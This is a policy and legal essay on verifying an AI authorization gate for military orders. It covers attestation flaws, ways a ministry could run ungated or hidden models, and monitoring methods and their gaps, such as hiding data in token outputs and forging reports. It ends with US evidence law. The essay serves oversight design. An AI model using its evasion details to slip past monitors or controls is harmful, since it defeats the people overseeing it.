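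Sakurai assumes that the organization signing the inventory is honest about physical access to its machines. If the ministry signed it, the certificate would rest only on another official's word. The audit office should sign the inventory instead, and be able to revoke a certificate the same day without waiting for the manufacturer. Rezabek and colleagues propose tying the report to a second security chip that the data center's owner certifies, but this has the same problem when the ministry is the owner.

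The seals in step 5 matter more than later inspections. An inspector can find a device that is still attached, but someone could steal a key in 15 minutes, remove the equipment and forge reports for years. An unexplained gap in the camera recording should therefore count as a possible key theft, even if the server looks untouched. Memory modules sometimes fail, so the two sides need a routine for opening the cage together to replace them. The ministry may object to an outsider's camera in a military server room, but the camera could point only at the cage, and the court could keep the recordings sealed unless a dispute arose.

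The ministry could also run one copy of the gate on an Intel processor and another on an AMD one, and have the terminals require both signatures. An attack that affects only AMD, such as *Mior*, would then not be enough. The second signature gives less protection against a physical device such as DDRop, which works on both manufacturers' processors. Running a second copy also creates another place from which secrets might leak, though the gate needs to hold few secrets apart from its keys.

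### Lowering confidence after a disclosure

When researchers disclose a flaw, the audit office has to decide what to do with new reports and with those already in its files.

| What researchers have shown | New reports | Old reports |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw with a fix that the report can confirm | Reject until the server shows the fix | Require other proof for the whole time the server had the flaw |
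| A physical attack with no fix | Accept only from servers under unbroken seal | Accept only for periods under unbroken seal |
| Software can extract the chip's root secret | Reject, and replace the chip | Treat as the ministry's own statement |
| A flaw in the connection protocol | Accept after changing the protocol | Check that the chip and the gate's key match the inventory |

This review should start from a date before the flaw was made public. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of their attack on January 6, 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it quiet until May 12. Sardar's team first warned a developer in October 2025, more than five months before the public vulnerability notice. Insiders may know about a flaw during these months, and a government with close ties to the manufacturer could hear of it before the court does. The statute could require the ministry to forward any confidential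 warning to the audit office on the day it arrives.

Official severity ratings are also a poor guide. Sardar and colleagues list a score of 7.5 out of 10 for the attested TLS flaw, 5.9 for an earlier software attack on AMD's protection, and none for TEE.fail, which never received an entry in the standard catalog of vulnerabilities. The manufacturers had already ruled physical attacks out of scope. An audit office that waited for a high score would not act on TEE.fail, the attack the ministry is best placed to use.

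A simple calculation shows how far confidence should fall. Suppose that, before seeing a report, the judge thinks it equally likely that the approved gate was running or not. If it was running, the report will match 99% of the time. If it wasn't, the report will match only if someone at the ministry forged or redirected it, which has probability *f*. After a matching report, the probability that the gate was running is:

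0.99 / (0.99 + *f*)

If *f* is 1%, the answer is 99%. If a new attack raises *f* to 20%, the answer falls to 83%, and at 50% it is 66%. The judge can't measure *f* precisely, but she can ask who could open the server, whether the seals held, whether anyone had the skill to carry out the attack, and how much the ministry stood to gain, since these determine *f*. A forged report is much more likely for the night of a disputed troop deployment than for an ordinary day, so the same flaw should reduce her confidence more in that night's report, which is the one that matters most.

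## Deployments that run outside the gate

The audit office's attestation reports cover only one virtual machine on one server. Even if the office has sealed the server cage, checked the chips against its own inventory and received a perfect report every hour for a year, the reports would not reveal whether the ministry also runs an ungated copy of the planning model in the basement.

The judge therefore needs to know whether the ministry has declared every relevant system and whether all of them report, a property called completeness. Gloria Z treats it as a matter of degree, with an auditor looking for an upper limit on undeclared computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a limit is hard to establish. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to show that a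 secret team doesn't exist. Inspectors usually start from the state's declarations and look for omissions. They also rely on computing power being finite, so each declared use they confirm leaves less for a hidden one.

The ministry could get around its gate in at least five ways.

| Way around the gate | What it takes | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| A second virtual machine on the attested server | One administrator and some spare capacity | Whoever monitors the whole server |
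| An undeclared server in a known data center | A few GPUs and space in a rack | Technicians, or someone reading the rack's power meter |
| A secret site | A room, electricity and discreet staff | Suppliers, builders and the staff |
| A different model from elsewhere | A subscription or a free download | The seller, if there is one |
| People who do the work without AI | Enough willing officers | The officers |

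Gloria Z points out that a server's hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model or no monitoring, and that neither machine could inspect the other. The hardware isolation that keeps the ministry's administrators out of the gate also keeps the gate from detecting the second machine.

The controls on the registered model do not apply to other models. Conditional key release can keep the ministry's own weights off unapproved machines, but it has no effect on a model that anyone can download. *Beyond Training* notes that small models on consumer hardware can now do work that used to require a cloud data center. It adds that the main legal thresholds, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, impose no duties on someone who only runs a model.

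The human route is less worrying than the others because it brings back the people whom the model replaced. A minister who plans an unlawful deployment on paper needs officers to write the orders, and one of them may refuse, as Colonel Kim did in Seoul. The gate therefore achieves part of its purpose even if it only makes plotters rely on officers again.

### How little computing power an unlawful plan needs

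Most methods for checking completeness come from research on treaties that would limit the training of very powerful models. Gloria Z gives an example from that field. A data center has 10,000 GPUs, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its declarations make every GPU look fully occupied, but the operator secretly diverts 1% of the capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1% = 10¹⁷ operations per second

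10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets 10²⁴ operations as the strict limit on a training run. Gloria Z rounds the time to about 100 days and calls the calculation rough. Even so, inspectors would have months to notice the diversion.

They would have far less time to notice someone running a model that already exists. A standard language model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token it writes, so a model with 400 billion weights would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations to write a 10,000-token plan. A training run at the treaty's limit uses enough computation to write 125 million such plans. GPUs run well below their rated speed when they serve a single user, but one server with eight GPUs could probably still write the plan in minutes.

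This difference in scale weakens nearly every check that treaty researchers have proposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. The ministry's hidden server would fall far below that threshold.

### Looking for hidden work on known machines

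Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared work on computers that inspectors know about from the existence of computers that inspectors don't know about. The checks below mainly address the first problem.

#### Reports from every chip

The audit office could require an attestation report from every processor and GPU in the ministry's data center, and treat a missing report as a failure. To rule out a second virtual machine, the reports would also have to cover the hypervisor, which a confidential virtual machine's own report leaves out. An approved hypervisor could then run only the virtual machines on a fixed list.

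An administrator could also run an ungated system between two reports, and the TPM's reset count would show only that someone had restarted the server. Baker and colleagues suggest using secure boot to make a chip's record of its work complete, so that the operator can't delete an entry or avoid creating one. They think the security features of current AI chips are probably too weak for this, and replacing four million GPUs would cost about $120 billion at the price they use. A ministry with a few dozen GPUs could replace them much more easily.

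They also describe chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a license. Such chips would be useless in a secret basement without licenses, but whoever issued the licenses could switch off the ministry's AI. To avoid this, Baker and colleagues propose that a few of the ministry's own chips issue the licenses. The audit office would watch all communication with those chips, so it would learn of every license but could not refuse one. This works only for chips with the licensing feature, so older chips would escape it.

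#### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work a group of chips could have done with the work its operator declared. If declared jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours, few are left for undeclared work.

An audit that accounts for nearly all GPU time isn't enough for the ministry. A room with 64 GPUs has 1,536 GPU-hours in a day, and running an eight-GPU server for one hour uses eight of them, or about 0.5%. An audit that accounted for 99% of the day's GPU-hours could miss such a server running for nearly two hours.

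The method works best where the chips are always busy, as in a large training run. A planning model may sit idle for most of the night, and the ministry would then have to prove that it was idle. For cases that inspectors can't otherwise resolve, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests turning the hardware off and continuing to check that it stays off. A ministry could do this with spare servers, but it would want its main planning system ready at all times.

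#### Power and network monitoring

Power meters can reveal work that the declarations omit. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for chips that use more electricity than their declared jobs need, or for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow. A meter on each rack would easily show that a supposedly idle server was busy at 3 a.m., but it would be much less useful during the day. Patterns of power and network traffic differ between training and everyday use, but they would not distinguish a lawful plan from an unlawful one, because producing either is everyday use.

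Network monitoring gives more detail. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose the following system:

1. Devices on every cable between the data center and the outside world hash the data that passes. They also overwrite technical fields and even out the timing of the traffic, since an operator could hide messages in either.
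2. The devices send only the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter on the cable gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leave with them.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same traffic.

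Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can watch what the other's devices send. The results so far are estimates, and the researchers still have to test the design on real hardware. The largest remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. A rerun may differ slightly from the original, and an operator could use the tolerated differences to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, the operator could smuggle 40 megabits per second out of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable calculations could bring this leak close to zero. Faked hardware failures would leak only about one kilobit a day.

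A troop order is much smaller than a model. A 300-character order takes up 2,400 bits, so at 0.1 bits per token the ministry could hide it in 24,000 tokens of ordinary answers. One GPU could generate that many in 12 seconds at the speed the paper estimates. An official inside the building could also read the plan on a screen and send nothing through the monitored cables. The system is designed only to stop the results of hidden work from leaving. Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared hardware "fully outside of the scope", so a server in the basement with its own connection would defeat the arrangement.

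#### Memory challenges

In a memory challenge, the overseer asks a machine an unpredictable question that it can answer quickly only if it already holds certain data. The audit office might send a random number and ask for a hash of that number joined to part of the model's weights. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) lists typical times of 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a server to read its own memory and one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server.

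The same method can show that a machine has no room for a second model. The overseer fills the unused memory with random data, then asks the machine for pieces of it. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours, so the ministry couldn't do this daily. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a probe elsewhere on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing.

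*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies related tests for cases in which the overseer can trust neither the server nor the GPU. The GPU is given a demanding calculation with a time limit, and a late answer may mean that it is busy with something else. The researchers describe the results as "heuristic indicators" of use, not proof, and the calculations can consume a lot of power.

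Memory challenges would not expose the ministry if the hidden users shared the registered model, already loaded in memory, and bypassed only the gate. The machine would still return correct answers about its weights, and there would be no second model to find.

#### Recomputation and sampling

The audit office can also rerun randomly chosen declared jobs to detect padded declarations. If the ministry claims ten GPU-hours for a job that needed six, the rerun reveals four hours that the ministry could have used for something else. Cankaya lists what the operator must record for an exact rerun: the hardware type, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. The audit office would also need secure computers powerful enough to run the ministry's model.

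The arithmetic is the same as for the test commands that the office sends to the gate. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *n* random checks will find at least one false record with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Cankaya gives these values:

| Records checked | Chance if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
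| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

These chances hardly depend on the number of records, which makes sampling attractive for large systems. But sampling is much better at finding repeated practices than single events. If one record in 100,000 conceals an unlawful order, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. The audit office should therefore check every listed order and sample only the routine requests, which are far more numerous.

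The formula also requires a complete inventory. If all the false work ran on the undeclared basement server, the audit office could check every declared record and find none false. After 300 clean checks, it could reasonably tell the judge that fewer than 1% of the declared records are false, but it would have learned nothing about the basement server.

### Finding machines that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten find that inspectors can mostly detect data centers equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, unless the owner tries to conceal them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's. With 100 GPUs, everything fits in a 12-meter container.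 If the owner does try to conceal the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden data center with even 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs.

Sales records help more at small scales, but they have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The ministry would need only eight, which would cost $240,000 at the price of $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues use. That amount could easily go unnoticed in a defense budget.

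A domestic court can question technicians under oath and may also be able to demand purchase orders, electricity bills and building plans. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblowers, interviews and other human sources could be ready for use within a year. The same methods suit small servers as well as large ones, because someone has to install them.

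Using a model from an outside seller leaves different records. *Beyond Training* reviews proposals that would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are and keep records. These proposals were designed for a few large customers with long training runs, and would be harder to apply to millions of short requests. A legislature could make the duty much more manageable by limiting it to government customers, but it would not cover a free model running on an officer's laptop.

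### Making the receiving end refuse unsigned commands

So far, the audit office has tried to find every AI system that might write an unlawful order. It could instead make sure that orders from these systems have no effect. The army's command terminals already reject listed orders that lack the gate's signature, and the ministry could extend this rule to weapons, databases and payment systems.

Suppose someone tries to pay a private militia from public funds. The treasury's payment system holds the gate's public key and uses it to check that the gate's signature covers the amount, the recipient and an expiry time. It also checks that nobody has used the same approval before. If any check fails, it doesn't pay. The same checks apply whether the request came from the registered model, a secret model or a clerk.

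The overseer's task becomes much smaller, because the audit office only has to show that each machine on a finite list refuses unsigned commands, not that no other AI system exists anywhere in the government. In Harack and colleagues' terms, this replaces a negative claim about unknown objects with a positive claim about declared ones. The office can test the machines by sending them unsigned commands, and the sampling formula works well here because the army keeps a register of its equipment. If four of 400 terminals have faulty software, testing 300 at random has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. That is higher than the formula's 95%, because the office never tests the same terminal twice.

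The checking component can also be small. Cankaya describes TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a separate device checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing any output. The design for its logic is 3,543 lines long. TrustGuard checks calculations rather than approvals, but its short design suggests that a device for holding back commands could be simple enough for experts to verify completely.

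This approach has several limits:

- Weapons have to work when the enemy jams communications. A missile battery can't wait for a signature from the capital, so the gate would have to sign permissions in advance, perhaps for one area and 24 hours. Anyone who controlled the battery could misuse it within those limits.
- Someone could copy a database to a machine that doesn't check signatures. The original database would have to treat a bulk export as a listed command. It would also have to recognize every way of searching the data, which the FBI's systems failed to do with the participants filter.
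- An official could split one large payment into many that fall below the approval limit. The payment system would have to add up related payments.
- Soldiers can obey a telephone call. The law could tell them to refuse any listed order without a valid signature, and give commanders a simple way to check. This would help an officer who wanted to refuse, but it wouldn't stop one who supported the coup.

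The military may also resist letting outsiders examine the software in its weapons. Harack and colleagues consider detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to verify between states, even after five years of serious effort, because of technical limits and political sensitivity. A country's own court is in a better position than a foreign rival but would face some of the same secrecy. The legislature would probably do better to start with payment systems, databases and command terminals.

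Signed commands protect least against advice and planning. Without needing a signed command, a secret model could identify the officers most likely to obey, work out which bridges to block and draft the decree that dissolves the legislature. Controls on databases would help a little, since a good arrest plan needs people's addresses and movements, but public information and old copies of the databases may be enough. Anyone using the plan would then have to carry it out themselves or find machines that still accept unsigned orders.

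### Whether raising the cost is enough

There is a strong case that no overseer can account for all of a government's own secret programs. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they monitor only what the other side chooses to show them. Baker and colleagues add that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. By that standard, even excellent attestation of the official gate adds little if it is easy to hide a server running outside it.

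Cankaya replies that the overseer doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Drawing on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, Cankaya assumes a cheat who wants to stay hidden. Such a person is deterred when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Anyone cheating has to evade every check, because the overseer needs to catch them only once. Secrecy is also expensive at scale. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could probably hide 100,000 GPUs under the sea, but that doing so would make sense only if concealment mattered more than cost or performance.

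How well this reasoning applies to the ministry depends on how many people know about the secret deployment and how long it runs. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that someone reports it within a year is about 91% with 20 people and about 30% with three. A large, long-running surveillance program is therefore at serious risk of exposure, while three loyal engineers with one server have a good chance of keeping it secret.

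If the minister's coup succeeds, there may be nobody left to punish him, so only the risk of being caught beforehand deters him. If three people know about the plan, the chance of a report in the final week is below 1%. His helpers may decide differently, because they could go to prison if the coup fails and may gain much less than he would if it succeeds.

The skeptics are therefore right that an overseer can't establish completeness for secret programs, and no court should accept a claim that it has. Their objection damages a treaty on training more than an authorization gate. Under a training treaty, a hidden model may itself be the danger, but much of the harm a gate is meant to prevent occurs only when a command reaches a weapon, a database or a bank account. If those systems refuse unsigned commands, the ministry gains much less from a hidden model. When the model is used for advice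 and planning, the risk of exposure remains the main deterrent, and it is weakest against a small group acting quickly.

The legislature can easily increase that risk by making it an offense to run an undeclared system for work that must go through the gate. A prosecutor who found the basement server would then have to prove only that it was running and that nobody had declared it, even if the engineers had erased every plan it wrote. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can likewise treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself.

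## Using attestation reports in court and in legislative oversight

The lawmakers' suit concerns an order that reached troops in the capital at 2:14 a.m. The audit office challenged the ministry's server at 2:00 and again at 3:00, and both attestation reports matched version 7 of the gate. The ministry argues that the order must therefore have had all three approvals, but the lawmakers reply that the reports prove much less.

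How a judge should handle this depends on the country's rules of evidence. The US federal rules make a good test case because they already cover computer output in some detail. An American court might dismiss the suit, since individual legislators usually can't sue over an injury to the legislature as a whole. But someone the soldiers had detained could raise the same questions.

### Getting a report admitted

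Before the ministry can use the 2:00 report, it has to authenticate the report by showing that it is what the ministry claims. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the report genuine. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party describe the process and show that it "produces an accurate result." A witness would explain measured boot, the chip's signature, and the nonce (a random number that shows the report isn't an old one).

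Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace that witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as the attestation report. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, and lawyers usually satisfy it by comparing hashes. Matching hashes show that the file in court is the same as the one in the audit office's archive, but they don't show which gate the ministry ran.

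Judges have written little about this. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Some of the opinions show how a careless certificate can fail. A Mississippi court refused to treat tracking data from a UPS truck as self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. The certificate for the 2:00 report should therefore explain how the chip makes a measurement and who checked it. Someone at the audit office should sign it, because a certificate from a ministry engineer would leave the judge relying on the ministry's word again.

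Even a perfect certificate shows only that the report is authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, stresses that a Rule 902(13) certificate does not assure reliability. The ministry also wants the judge to conclude from a string of characters that the approved gate was running, and drawing that conclusion takes expertise. Under Rule 702, the ministry must show that its expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

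The judge can also appoint an expert under Rule 706. Both sides can question the expert before trial and cross-examine them during it, and in most civil cases the judge divides the cost between the parties. For a gate, appointing an expert is probably the best use of the rules, because the lawmakers' own expert may never get into the server room.

#### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to some machine output that a party offers without an expert. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" except simple scientific instruments, which probably included attestation reports. Most commenters thought that term too broad, and in May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to products of artificial intelligence. Its new definition still includes machines that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals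 that people set. Read literally, the definition could cover a gate that blocks orders or a verifier that issues a pass, even if both only compare numbers.

The redraft would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to the Texas Law Review essay, it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent it back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says an October symposium was to consider whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until a rule takes effect, a careful party would call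 an expert anyway.

#### How much weight the report deserves

Admitting the report only allows the judge to consider it. The committee's draft note on Rule 707 lists questions that would also help her decide how much it proves: whether anyone tested the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps and deletes, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether the other side knows enough to challenge it. The note also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

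The lawmakers might point out that researchers have forged attestation reports with cheap equipment. Under the committee's separate draft rule on deepfakes, a party alleging that an item is fake would have to offer some evidence before the other side had to prove it genuine. The draft covers only generative AI, but a judge could reason the same way about an allegedly forged report. The committee cites a ruling in which an appeals court upheld the decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nobody had connected the demonstration to the case.

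That approach is fair when both sides can investigate, but in this suit the ministry controls the building where any forgery would have happened. So a broken seal or a gap in the camera recording should be enough to make the ministry prove that the report is genuine.

The ministry has a motive to forge a passing report but almost none to forge a failing one. A failure can still have an innocent cause, such as an outdated reference value. The judge should therefore ask whether anyone could have faked a pass and whether anyone can explain a failure.

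### What each witness could swear to

No single expert can truthfully testify that "the gate was working."

| Fact the ministry needs | Who could swear to it |
|---|---|
| The chip signed these measurements after the 2:00 request | A cryptographer who checked the signature, certificates and nonce, assuming that nobody else had the key |
| The measurements belong to version 7 | A reviewer who compiled version 7 from its source code |
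| Version 7 refuses orders without three valid approvals | An expert who read the code or checked a formal proof |
| The disputed order passed through this gate | An expert who found the gate's signature on the order in a terminal's records |
| Nobody had stolen the chip's key | Nobody with certainty, though an inspector could say that the seals were unbroken |
| The three officials understood what they approved | Only the officials |

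The most important part of the cryptographer's testimony is the assumptions it depends on. The ministry's lawyer will want a plain statement that the approved gate was loaded, and the lawmakers' lawyer will want the witness to admit that the report could be false. An honest witness should include the assumptions in the answer and explain what would have to go wrong for them to fail.

### The Post Office's Horizon software

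Britain's Post Office cases show what can happen when courts trust a computer by default. *The Law Commission and section 69* (Christie, 2023) describes an older British rule that made computer evidence inadmissible unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly. A presumption that computers work properly replaced that rule in 2000, on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform. The Post Office had argued for the change, warning in a 1995 letter that prosecutions would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*.

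The Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon worked. Defendants couldn't prove it was faulty, largely because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could produce false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

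Attestation might have made these trials worse. The branches were running the official software, so their reports would have matched it, and a prosecutor could have told the jury that the hardware had verified the system. A measurement of the program also would not have revealed that someone at Fujitsu had changed a branch's data. A court would make the same mistake if it presumed that a gate worked because its report matched.

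Reform has been slow. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to a criminal justice bill that would have abolished the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to work through procedural rules instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the lawmakers who had spoken. The rules it signed in June, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, left the part on hearsay unchanged, and neither step removed the presumption.

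The committee had good reason to warn of "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove that a computer worked in every case that used its output, since most cases now do. But a country would have only a few authorization gates, and they would control some of its most dangerous commands. A legislature could keep a general presumption for shop tills and phone bills and still require the government to prove that its gate works.

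During the debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament). The lawmakers have the same problem. A statute could give the court's expert access to the gate's source code, settings and test results as soon as either side relies on a report.

### What voting machines and slot machines show

Public bodies have compared software hashes for years. Under the US federal certification program for voting machines, an accredited laboratory compiles the approved software and records its hashes, which election officials can compare with those of the software on their own machines. In Brazil, the electoral court oversees the voting software, opens the code to political parties and other institutions, and publishes the hashes after a public signing ceremony. The parties can then check the machines. A court can therefore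 take part in this kind of work without all its judges knowing how to program.

Gambling regulators also check slot machines against approved versions. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a computer specialist at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, altered the inspectors' test equipment so that it planted a hidden program in the machines it tested. The program paid out when a player inserted coins in a certain pattern. The audit office's verifier for the gate could be tampered with in the same way, so the court's expert should rerun a sample of its checks on a separate computer with separately written software.

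Election specialists in the United States don't rely on hashes alone. The federal guidelines adopted in 2021 call for systems in which an undetected software error can't cause an undetectable change in the result, which usually means paper ballots that officials can count by hand. The gate could have a similar backup, with each of the three offices keeping its own paper register of approvals. The audit office would compare the registers with the list of orders the army received. If the army received 31 orders but the legal directorate's register contains only 30 approvals, something is wrong, whatever the chip reported.

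Germany's constitutional court took a stricter view in 2009, when it rejected the voting machines used in a federal election because citizens couldn't check the essential steps without specialist knowledge. Few citizens could check an attestation report either, but a public count of orders and approvals would at least be understandable to them.

### Covering the time between reports

A report describes a machine at one moment, but the disputed order arrived between two reports. If the server uses a TPM, the expert can compare the restart counts and register values in the 2:00 and 3:00 reports. If they match, then during that hour the server didn't restart or load any other software that it measures. On a confidential virtual machine, the expert could compare the gate's public key instead, if the gate creates a new key each time it starts. Neither comparison rules out an attack on the running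 gate's memory.

The audit office should combine scheduled requests, which produce a regular record, with surprise ones. If the surprise requests arrive at random and on average every 30 minutes, the chance that at least one of them reaches an altered gate that runs for *t* minutes is:

1 − e^(−t/30)

That is about 86% for an hour but only 28% for ten minutes, so the restart records matter most for short changes. The ministry should record the time, reason and responsible official for every restart and update, and the audit office should request a new report immediately afterwards. If the chip's restart count rises by two and the ministry's record contains only one restart, the ministry has to explain the other.

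#### When no report arrives

Networks fail, and even a server that answers 99.9% of hourly requests will miss about nine a year, so one missing report proves little by itself. But if the failures are random, the chance of losing the report for any particular hour is one in 1,000. A gap during a disputed deployment is therefore much more suspicious than a gap at another time.

Existing US law doesn't deal well with missing attestation reports. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge assume that lost electronic information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. The rule also covers only information that a party should have preserved, so it doesn't apply to a report that was never created because an official unplugged the server.

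A statute can fill this gap by requiring the court to presume, after a short grace period for faults, that the gate was off from the last good report until the next one, unless the ministry proves otherwise. The ministry could do so with network records, the paper registers or the testimony of the technician who fixed the fault. In a criminal trial the prosecution would still have to prove its case, so the presumption should apply only to civil suits and audits.

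### What a legislature can require

Forethought's essay on government AI suggests a practical route in the United States, which is to add provisions to the bills Congress has to pass every year for the military and the intelligence agencies. Forethought argues that this is easier than passing a separate law. It also proposes treating logs of government AI use as federal records, which would make it harder to destroy the gate's logs lawfully. Its proposal to let whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress might help Congress hear about an undeclared server that sends no reports.

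The statute should require the original signed reports, because the NSA's written summaries misled a court for more than two years. It should also specify which systems must report and when, and set a deadline for the ministry to explain a failure. An alarm that the gate is off should reach the legislature's duty officer within minutes. By comparison, the surveillance court's 2025 opinion, which discussed the FBI's search tool, had to go to congressional committees within 45 days, according to the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025). That is reasonable for a legal ruling but far too slow for an alarm.

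Someone also has to understand the alarm. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, calls for independent technical bodies with security clearance to verify that AI safeguards in classified systems are "functioning" and not merely written into contracts. Two kinds of existing US institution could do part of this work.

The first is an inspector general, a watchdog inside a department. Inspectors general usually have good access and can investigate quickly. But the secretary of defense can halt an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must then be notified. The president can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

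GAO's head is safer from dismissal than an inspector general because GAO works for Congress, but GAO has weaker access to records. Agencies must generally give it records, with exceptions for some intelligence activities, and it can sue if they refuse. But in 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that GAO's head had no standing to bring it. Sending every report to the inspector general and GAO at the same time would protect against the weaknesses of each and avoid a dispute over access after something had gone wrong.

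### Why American legislators should not hold an approval key

If Congress can check the gate, it may seem natural to let Congress approve the orders too. Two Supreme Court decisions make this risky.

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. The attorney general's office let him stay in the country, and the House of Representatives used a statutory veto to reverse that decision. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights in this way only by passing a bill in both houses and presenting it to the president. A gate that required a committee's signature before troops could move would probably fail the same test.

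*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law that let the head of GAO decide spending cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress can remove the head of GAO, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. If GAO held one of the gate's three approval keys, it would be deciding whether the executive could act.

Some less obvious powers might cause the same trouble. For example, if the gate had to wait for a receipt from GAO, GAO could delay an order. An automatic receipt would reduce the problem, but it would be safer for an executive office or a court to send it. GAO could still keep its own reference values, as long as they didn't determine which software the Pentagon could run.

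The Court in *Chadha* accepted laws that require an agency to report a decision and wait before carrying it out. Congress could therefore require 30 days' notice of a new gate version, with an exception for emergency patches, and pass a law if it objected. Congress has also kept writing requirements for committee approval into statutes since 1983. Agencies often comply, but a president planning to misuse the military would have a strong reason not to.

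These limits are American. Germany's parliament, for example, must approve armed deployments abroad, so a German gate could reasonably check for its consent.

### Giving an answer without revealing the system

The government may refuse to produce the reports. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), widows of civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report contained secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted the claim without requiring a judge to read the document. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the plane's secret equipment. A successful state secrets claim can end a suit, so an executive branch that disliked an attestation report might well make one.

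A signed pass-or-fail statement from an expert with security clearance makes that claim harder to justify. The statement would also give the time, the reference value's number in the shared log, and a hash of the full report, which the court would keep under seal.

The lawmakers would learn the result but not the firmware versions or the code. If a later government declassified the report, anyone could confirm that it was the document the expert had checked. Someone could discover a short secret, such as the name of a military unit, by hashing every unit's name and looking for a match. The expert can prevent this by adding a long random number to the secret before hashing it.

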